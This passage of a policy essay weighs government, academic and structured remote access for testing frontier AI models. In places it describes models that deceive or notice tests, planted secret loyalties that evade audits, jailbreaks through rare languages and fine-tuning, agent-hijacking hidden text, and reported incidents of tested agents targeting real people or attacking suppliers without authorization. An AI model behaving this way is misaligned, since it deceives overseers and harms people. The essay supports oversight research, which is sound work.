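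This kind of access falls short when a model is deceptive. Written reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is doing, and Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models' explanations of their decisions tend to be unfaithful. Removing the filters doesn't help if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. In that case activations may be the only evidence available, which is why Apollo asked for them, but the poor results on new types of lie show that they may not be enough either.

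### Training records instead of weights

Evaluators can learn some things more easily from the records of how a company trained its model. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" access, and it covers code, training data, design decisions and the results of internal tests. Auditors can use the test results to focus on what the company didn't test, and the training data to trace a fault to its source. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found in one experiment that black-box methods never detected a loyalty planted in a model unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured, while a check of the training data flagged it.

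Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which one team found a model's hidden objective and another team with only API access did not. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more.

Records cannot fully replace access to the model, because an auditor has to confirm that they describe the system the company built. Using records also does little to reduce the security team's work, because they can reveal training methods, which are harder to protect than weights.

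## The case for cleared government evaluators

A developer that wants thorough testing but few outsiders could reserve the most sensitive tests for government staff with security clearances. The government has already vetted these staff, can have them work in guarded buildings on isolated networks, and can prosecute them if they leak. They should also pass the vetting in the draft SL5 standard more easily than most outsiders.

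Cleared staff can also draw on intelligence about real attackers. To judge whether a model would help a terrorist group, a tester has to know what the group can already do and where it gets stuck. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build this knowledge into their tests. Without it, a private evaluator might dismiss an answer that supplies the one step a group is missing, or raise the alarm over something attackers already know.

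A public body has no rival model to sell and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. It can also act on what it finds. If a new model is good at breaking into hospital networks, a private evaluator can tell the developer and perhaps publish a warning, while a government can help the hospitals fix the flaws before release. But this power makes developers wary. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the RUSI study of third-party access, says in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British and American institutes test by agreement and don't regulate anyone.

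### What the UK's institute has tested

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute began testing frontier models in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. Its early pre-release tests included an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested jointly with its US counterpart in late 2024. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), says that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. He also says AISI helped developers fix critical vulnerabilities. He is describing his own institute's work, but such help gives developers a reason to keep cooperating.

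In 2026, AISI tested models with some of their safeguards off. As a "trusted testing partner", it can disable developers' cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with hacking (*Incident Report*, 2026). Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its launch. AISI found the model significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

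Testing with filters switched off is part of AL1, the lowest access level, and gives testers much less than Apollo wants. So AISI's record shows that developers will trust a government institute with less restricted models, but not that they would let it read activations or compute gradients. Government status also didn't prevent a serious incident in July 2026, when agents that AISI was testing targeted real people online.

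### The American centre and classified tests

The US centre, CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, reports a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, but gives no results. That total isn't comparable with AISI's 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

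Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that by October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

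The need for cleared evaluators is most obvious for nuclear weapons. Much of what a tester needs to know about weapon design is classified, so a private evaluator could not write the right questions or grade the answers. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, to test what its Claude models reveal. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter, developed with the agency, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Officials can contribute secret knowledge to such a filter without publishing it, but outsiders then have little way to check whether the filter catches the right conversations.

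Some tests also need a setting that only a government has. In June 2026, US intelligence agencies reportedly ran Mythos against their own classified systems, and the model found weaknesses within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the report rests on one unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press, and that the official did not say the model had exploited the flaws. The exercise probably taught the agencies as much about their own defences as about the model, but a private evaluator couldn't have run it.

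### The US government's preview of new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary procedure under which the government could examine the most capable models early. The order describes these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
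2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities through a classified benchmarking process, which also sets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model crosses it.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
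4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order says that nothing in this procedure authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It doesn't specify what kind of access the government would get, so a developer might provide anything from an ordinary interface to a version without filters. It does call for protections against leaks, insider threats and the theft of intellectual property.

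The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside the preview, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The 30-day maximum amounts to 20 to 22 business days, about the length of the shortest test that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The order gives independent evaluators no role. They might get access later as trusted partners, but the order has no published criteria for choosing those partners.

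The order also creates a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find and fix software flaws. This supports the argument that governments can act on what they find. But the preview gives officials no power to delay a release, so a developer could hear that its model was dangerous and still release it on schedule.

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Without the framework or the results, outsiders can't tell whether the review changed the model.

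### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to selected companies and institutions because it was so good at finding security flaws. The EU wanted access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic proposed giving the agency access in late May, but the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope.

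According to Mediafax, one open question was how much of European systems Anthropic could see while officials used the model. Access can expose the government's secrets as well as the developer's. The US government was another obstacle. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had told Brussels it needed US permission, and that the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments.

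On 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic cut off all customers because it couldn't easily comply otherwise. As worded, the order would also have covered AISI's British staff, but AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

The White House later eased the restrictions, and on 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, and Business Standard cites a source who said the UK's institute had not received that version either. In its statement, the Commission didn't say whether ENISA could switch off filters or how long its access would last. Anthropic declined to comment.

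OpenAI was quicker, giving the EU its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May, and by September ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The delay over Mythos therefore reflected one company's terms and the US government's treatment of one model, and doesn't show that American developers generally refuse foreign agencies.

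### Secret findings

If only cleared staff run the deepest tests, the public may never learn what they found. Under the US preview, neither the government nor a developer has to publish results or even disclose that a test took place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could also widen or narrow its review without telling the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

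The usual defence of secrecy is that details would help attackers. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which supports the White House's approach, argues that the preview is really meant to give the government a head start on cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to hide test questions and unfixed flaws, but a weak one for hiding which companies took part or what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

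Britain's experience suggests that a government can publish more without revealing much sensitive information. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has since published findings on several named models and a detailed account of its own July incident.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government they were meant to check.

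### Changes of government

An institute's priorities can change with the people in power. CAISI renegotiated its agreements to suit a new administration, and in June a single letter from the commerce secretary interrupted access to two models. Companies also have reasons to please whoever is in office. As RUSI's commentary points out, trusted-partner status may help a developer win government contracts, while a developer that has fallen out with Washington has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Washington had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models.

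Defenders of government evaluators can answer that private evaluators' access is no more secure, since a developer can end it whenever it likes. That is true of voluntary arrangements, and a law could protect public testers better than a contract protects private ones. Hurel wants governments and companies to agree on published access levels and criteria for a review. Developers could then cite a common standard when an official asks for more access. A determined government could still depart from the standard, but the departure would be visible.

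### Agencies that want the capability

An agency may come to value a model for the ability it is supposed to restrain. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it. The executive order lists cultivating advanced AI capabilities among its aims, and Semafor's column counts an advantage in offensive hacking as a benefit of the preview. An agency with this interest might recommend limited access for everyone else while it keeps using the model, or keep secret a flaw that the software's developer could have fixed.

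The reply is that the same government has to protect its own networks, and that the June test gave it a strong reason to get flaws fixed. The clearinghouse gives it a way to do that. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a preview to keep a capability for itself, but the process is secret, so this would be hard to detect. Leaving the test to a civilian body would reduce the conflict of interest. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its evaluations can include staff from other agencies, so the separation is incomplete.

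### Countries without an institute

Most governments have neither a testing institute nor an agreement with a frontier developer. Even the EU, whose market developers can hardly ignore, waited more than three months after Anthropic's offer. A smaller country would probably wait longer. RUSI's commentary predicts that exclusion will push governments towards national models or open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

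Supporters of government testing want the existing institutes to share their work. AISI has agreements with Australia and Germany and belongs to an international network that met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation. Its 2024 agreement with the US went further by including shared access to models. But AISI's reported lack of access to Mythos 5.1 suggests that even a close partner can't count on getting the newest model. The institutes can share methods and published findings more easily, because doing so doesn't require a developer to admit another country's staff.

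A country left out could also test open-weight models itself. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The country could learn from such tests, after a delay, what attackers might do, but not whether the safeguards on the closed models work.

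## The case for broad access by academics and independent researchers

Few outside testers see frontier models before release, and they look for a short list of dangers. The Future of Life Institute names nine groups that tested GPT-5. The British and American government institutes both worked on cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Only the team from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, looked at content safety and "psychosocial harms", such as damage to users' mental health. Academics and independent researchers argue that scrutiny depends on how many people examine a model and how free they are, as well as on how deeply a few of them may examine it.

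### What more people can find

Some flaws are found only because someone with unusual knowledge looks for them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many problems that outsiders found in models already on sale. Some researchers got past safeguards by using languages that are rare in training data. Others removed the safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney found a "visual plagiarism problem". Security agencies are unlikely to look for plagiarism, libel, bias or sexual images made without the subject's consent.

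Having many research groups test a model can partly make up for weak access. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of finding a flaw through the ordinary customer interface. If 14 groups work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, about the same as for one specialist team with deep access and a 50% chance of success. With 50 groups it is 92%. But groups read the same papers and try similar prompts, so they tend to miss the same flaws. And if a flaw shows only in a model's activations, no number of groups can find it through the customer interface.

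Other scientists also need to be able to repeat a result. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that no leading company published tests of its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce. A year later, disclosure of basic facts about models had improved little. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. A researcher whose result differs from the company's may not know whether the model has changed, a separate filter affected the output, or the company made a mistake.

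Academics can also publish without permission from an agency or a client. That freedom is worth less if the AI company can close the account they need for their next study.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Companies' terms of service commonly forbid jailbreaking and attempts to get harmful answers, but safety researchers have to try both. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect the people involved. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist's account without explanation. Researchers also said they chose tamer topics to stay out of trouble. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from informal discussions among people already doing such research. It therefore can't show how common suspensions are, and it leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely.

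The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and would not bring claims under the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. It would also waive any terms of service that ban the research. The legal threat has some precedent. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

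Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an appeal to anyone it suspended and restore accounts it closed by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review of applications, and could not reject research because the results might embarrass it.

In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

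Longpre and colleagues insist that an AI company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. However, no company can promise immunity from prosecution, and generating some kinds of images is a crime regardless of purpose. Researchers who test whether models will generate such images would need the state to grant them legal protection.

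The legal promise is easier to defend than the technical one, because a court can judge a researcher's conduct afterwards and anyone who broke the rules loses the protection. But an attacker posing as a researcher could use a protected account to keep trying jailbreaks until one worked, and a later review couldn't take back the information he had obtained. Longpre and colleagues propose having universities or non-profits vet people in advance. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, approve its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. If companies chose only a few partners, though, researchers elsewhere would be no better off.

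### Flaws that affect several companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may not know whom to tell. The same prompt often works on several companies' models, and a flaw in one model can affect every business that builds on it. At a 2024 workshop described on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology blog, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted this with ordinary software testing, which has rules about whom to inform and when. When he found flaws in AI models, he wrote a paper and posted it online. His work included stealing parts of a production language model, so a careless disclosure could have helped others do the same.

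*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a fuller system. According to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection, the paper found that many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one of the companies affected. It proposes safe harbours, a common standard for reports and a central service that passes each report to everyone who needs it. It also recommends that governments buying AI favour systems that outsiders have tested. A central service would reach more companies than a single researcher could, but it would hold a collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security.

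*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers should require safe harbours if companies don't adopt them. It points to the European Union, which already protects independent research on social media platforms. Its finding that none of seven large developers fully protected outside research comes from the 2024 study, so it doesn't account for later progress.

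### What developers have adopted

Several companies have taken partial steps to support outside testing. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic later offered rewards for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, permits stress tests and adversarial attacks, but Klyman and colleagues found no explicit promise of legal protection for the people who run them.

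In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support the researcher if somebody else does. This comes close to the legal half of the original proposal. But according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes. Under its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to agree the timing with the company. It also limits them to doing the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, which suits research on software bugs better than studies of how often a model misbehaves.

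Bug bounties, which pay for reported flaws, are a narrower form of permission. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March. It covers flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. For its biology bounty, OpenAI selects applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. This makes sense for a working method of getting weapons advice, but it removes the freedom to publish that makes independent research useful. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* adds that OpenAI doesn't show which reports it has rejected or why, so outsiders can't judge whether it applies the rules fairly.

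### Current researcher-access programmes

Researchers can apply to developers for credit, funding or a subscription. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers programmes up to early June 2026, and on the developers' announcements.

| Programme | What researchers receive | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 of API credit | Standard models; safety topics that Anthropic considers a priority |
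| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credit | Work on responsible deployment and social effects; quarterly review |
| Google DeepMind's AI Safety Research Fund | Grants from a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year; possibly access to models and research infrastructure | Access depends on a further agreement |
| Thinking Machines' safety research grants | Model access and support for up to six months | Selection by relevance, feasibility and quality of method; regular check-ins |
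| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free ChatGPT Plus for the applicant and up to two collaborators | First come, first served in the November 2026 round |

A thousand dollars pays for a modest study, with a little over 3 cents for each of the 30,000 queries needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 behaviour. That may be enough for short questions but not for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. As of July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also applied their normal usage policies to their credits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The credits could therefore pay for researchers' queries without giving them permission to attempt a jailbreak.

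The largest programme is mainly for people who want to use AI in their work. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave, for up to 65,000 places, and chose the initial 10,000 by lottery (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). In November the company expanded the scheme to as many as 200,000 researchers (OpenAI, *Broadening access to AI for scientists*). A chemist can use the ChatGPT subscription to analyse her results, but it doesn't let a safety researcher read activations or switch off filters.

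Developers give deeper access to far fewer people. Anthropic reserves it for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI for assessors it trusts. Anthropic once gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Letting companies choose who gets access can also lead to favouritism. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped applicants be accepted.

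### The same access as staff

*Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026) proposes giving selected outsiders the same models as a developer's employees. These outsiders would include safety researchers, auditors and people working on defences against cyberattacks or pandemics, but not the general public. Nardo expects outsiders to use AI for much of their research, and mainly worries that if employees have a better model, safety work inside the company will speed up while everyone else falls behind.

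Nardo lists five ways this could happen. The company may never release its best model, or may release it months later. It may add safeguards that block legitimate work, charge more than outsiders can pay, or let only employees train the model for a particular task. Nardo expects the first two to matter most and thinks public models will probably trail internal ones by three to six months.

A fixed delay in access would put outsiders further behind as AI progress accelerated. Nardo takes an example from a forecasting model in which the best AI in February 2029 makes software research 84 times faster. An AI three months older makes it 9 times faster, and one six months older only 3.3 times, so employees would have about a 9-fold advantage over outsiders with a three-month delay and a 25-fold advantage over those with a six-month delay. These figures depend on a forecast of explosive growth,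 and Nardo says they probably overstate the gap because many outsiders do other kinds of research. The argument still holds if the gap is smaller, but it is less urgent.

One reply to Nardo points out that using a model and studying it require different things. An auditor who wants help writing code needs the newest model and plenty of computing time. A researcher who studies deception may prefer an older model that she can fine-tune and whose activations she can read. Giving outsiders the same access as staff would help with both only if it included fine-tuning and reading activations.

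Nardo thought safeguards were not yet a serious obstacle, but several readers disagreed. One said cyber filters had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. Another reported that Apollo couldn't use Anthropic's Fable without its filters on AI research, whereas METR had publicly confirmed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions. Readers also disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal special access. Secrecy might protect evaluators from thieves and spare the company further requests, but it makes it harder for the public to tell when a company has refused access needed for a test.

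Parity would extend to unreleased models, which a security team has the most reason to protect. According to the same reply, companies will increasingly want internal interfaces that remain safe even if an attacker takes over an employee's account. Once these exist, opening them to a smaller group of outsiders should cost less and add little risk. That is plausible, but it depends on the interfaces working and on how well the outsiders protect their own accounts.

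Better security may not be enough to get outsiders access. Nardo notes that Anthropic first offered Mythos to organisations with critical computer systems, and didn't choose them for having the best security. Since then, the US government has become more involved. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that wanted to give academics the same access as its staff might therefore need government approval.

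### Whether open-weight models are a substitute

A security team can argue that academics don't need its company's model because they can download another company's. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, which is a short gap by the standards of academic research. A professor with an open model can inspect every weight, repeat an experiment years later and attack the safeguards without getting an account banned. DeepSeek has also published versions of its models from different stages of training, which few closed developers would show to outsiders.

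Open models work well for general questions. Researchers can use them to develop interpretability tools, find new kinds of attack and, as Che and colleagues did, study how training suppresses knowledge.

Cost is an obstacle, since not everyone who may download a model can afford to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a component available from making it accessible. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so just loading it would require 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) reduces this problem through a shared service that remotely runs several researchers' code on a large model.

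Researchers can't use an open model, however cheap, to test a closed developer's filters, which run on the developer's servers and may rely on monitoring and account checks. Tests on open models also reveal little about unreleased models. If the best public models trail internal ones by three to six months, as Nardo expects, open models would be seven to ten months behind the models the company's own staff use.

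Open and closed models also differ because each developer trains its models differently. Two models with the same benchmark score can flatter users to different degrees, favour different political views or have different hidden objectives. If a researcher finds no secret loyalty in Alibaba's Qwen, she still doesn't know whether Claude has one. Epoch's four-month figure measures the lag in capability, so it doesn't show how long an open model takes to develop the same faults as a closed one, if it ever does.

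The supply of open models also depends on their developers. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with publishing its frontier weights. In its 2026 entry for Meta, the institute mentioned only that evaluators had early access to versions of Muse Spark. Open weights can also come with legal conditions. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 ended if somebody used the model's answers in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

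Open-weight models are therefore a good substitute when researchers want to learn how language models work, but a poor one when they want to know whether a particular company's product is safe.

### Cleared officials, many academics, or both

The table compares government testing as it works now with broad access on the terms that academics usually get.

| | Cleared government testers | Broad academic access |
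|---|---|---|
| Depth | Models with some safeguards off; classified tests | Mostly the customer interface; full access only to open-weight models |
| Number of reviewers | Staff of a few institutes and agencies | Potentially thousands |
| Speed | Can begin before release | Usually begins after release; a finding may come within days or take months |
| Publication | The agency decides; the US preview requires none | The researcher decides, often after a delay for repairs |
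| Range of harms | Mainly cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear | Also bias, plagiarism, privacy, mental health and failures in less common languages |
| Exposure to theft | Few vetted people, but with access to sensitive models | Low for each customer account; higher if many people get internals or unreleased models |

The last row is partly a judgement. RUSI (2026) left government testers and regulators out of its study of third-party access, so the study doesn't show which group would add more risk.

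The two approaches suit different stages of a model's life. Before release, a small cleared team can test for weapons and hacking capabilities without exposing the model to thousands of people. After release, the public can already use the model through the customer interface, so letting academics test it there under a safe harbour adds little to the risk of theft.

A company can also grade access, giving a few people deep access and many people shallow access. Anthropic announced three tiers in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and work much like employees. Supporters of broad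 access would want more freedom for the lowest tier, because people who see less have fewer secrets to leak.

Another difficulty is that only six people, all from METR, have the top level of access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A larger group outside could help by telling them where to look. For example, a linguist might notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili but not in English. The embedded team could then check the training data and filters for the cause, and publish enough detail for the linguist to test whether the company's fix had worked.

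## The case for controlled remote access

People who favour controlled remote access think the conflict between security and outside testing is largely an engineering problem. A researcher can experiment on a model without a copy of its weights, because the developer already has computers that hold the weights and can run the experiment and send her the result.

### Using a model without holding it

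Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. He pointed out that a model is both a file that anyone can copy and a tool that people can use without seeing the file. Once a developer has shared the file, the recipient can remove the safeguards or pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. Sharing part of the file doesn't solve the problem, because users get either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it. For example, when Microsoft researchers worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online.

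Under structured access, the developer keeps the model's weights and lets others use the model remotely. It sets rules about who may use the model and for what, and it stops users from getting around them by altering or rebuilding the model. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API to customers it had approved. He thought researchers could benefit from structured access too. An outsider could upload a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results. He left open how detailed the results could be before they helped someone rebuild the model.

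A slightly older idea applies to information of any kind. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe systems that enforce rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. A sniffer dog, for example, can show that a bag is free of explosives without revealing what else is in it. Such systems are useful because owners lose control of information once someone else has a copy, and because it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driver who proves her age with a licence also reveals her address. A trusted third party could look at everything and report only the answer, but someone would have to oversee that party.

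Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. The last column of the table shows how each part applies to a remote test of an AI model.

| Component | What it guarantees | In a remote test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The evaluator runs her test without seeing the weights |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | The results don't reveal the weights |
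| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The model under test is the one customers use |
| Output verification | The calculation was the agreed one | The score really comes from the evaluator's test |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake can rely on the rules | Neither side can change the terms alone |

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers provides only the first of these.

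### What researchers ask for

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out which operations an interface should offer. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining background material such as training data or related models of different sizes.

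Ordinary APIs had supported little of this research. Only six of the 66 papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability did. The search began with papers from five AI organisations and ended in April 2023, so it overrepresents people with inside access and misses later improvements to APIs. However, seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, also said in interviews that access often determined which projects they pursued.

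Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" with token scores, fine-tuning, stable model versions, families of related models and better information about the models. They left out activations. Interpretability researchers often need to change a model's internals as well as read them, and one interviewee said they currently needed "full code access". Another interviewee thought researchers could trace how a model processes information without seeing the numbers. A more pessimistic interviewee thought even this would reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

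Researchers can do some of this work remotely. They can train a probe on activations without seeing them, as long as the server feeds the activations to the probe. They can also switch off part of a model and observe how its answers change, without knowing the values they switched off.

### Four ways to run a test remotely

The simplest method is an interface with extra functions. The evaluator sends a prompt and asks for token probabilities or the activations at a chosen layer. The developer's server runs the model and returns those numbers. The evaluator gets them at once and can use them to choose her next prompt. But she can use only the functions the developer has built, so she may have to wait for a new function before she can try a new research method.

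With fine-tuning as a service, the evaluator uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator tests the copy through the interface. Both the original model and the copy stay on the developer's servers. Shevlane suggested that developers vet each proposed change for safety. A test of whether harmful training can undo a model's safeguards would probably fail vetting designed for customers, so evaluators need separate rules. Bucknall and Trager add that developers should explain how their fine-tuning works, since researchers otherwise can't compare its effects on different models.

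An evaluator can also submit code. She writes a program using a mock version of the system, the developer's staff read and approve it, and the program then runs on the real model. This is more flexible than a fixed set of functions, because the program can examine millions of activations and return only a single number. It comes close to what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. The drawback is that staff must read each program carefully, since a malicious one could hide weights in results that look harmless, and each follow-up question may need another review. However, submitted code suits the isolated networks in the draft SL5 standard better than a live interface does, because those networks allow only tested and signed code.

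The fourth method is a secure research environment, which national statistics offices use for confidential records about people and businesses. An approved researcher works in a controlled room or remote workspace. She can explore the data and change her analysis as she goes, but she can't download anything. Staff check each result before releasing it and might hold back a table if one cell describes only one or two people.

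An AI developer could give evaluators the same freedom, but its staff would find the results harder to check. Staff can check a table by counting the people it covers, but they can't tell by looking at a file of activations whether someone has hidden part of the weights in it. A cautious developer would release only small results that a person can understand, such as test scores and short written findings, and limit their total size.

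Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site, where the company can fully control access. They think this is difficult now, partly because governments may resist inspections by foreigners. For remote tests, they recommend several layers of protection, including isolated networks, limited bandwidth and logs that nobody can alter. They also discuss encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it, but say it is far from ready for modern language models.

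### OpenMined's pilots on recommendation algorithms

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, piloted the code-submission method with social media companies. The pilots grew out of the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand to combat extremist content online. Its members wanted outsiders to be able to study recommendation algorithms. But *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* explains that the relevant information was held by several platforms, often in guarded facilities and under complex legal requirements. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced that they would support OpenMined in building tools for such studies. OpenMined reports that Microsoft pledged $500,000.

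Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the pilot at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

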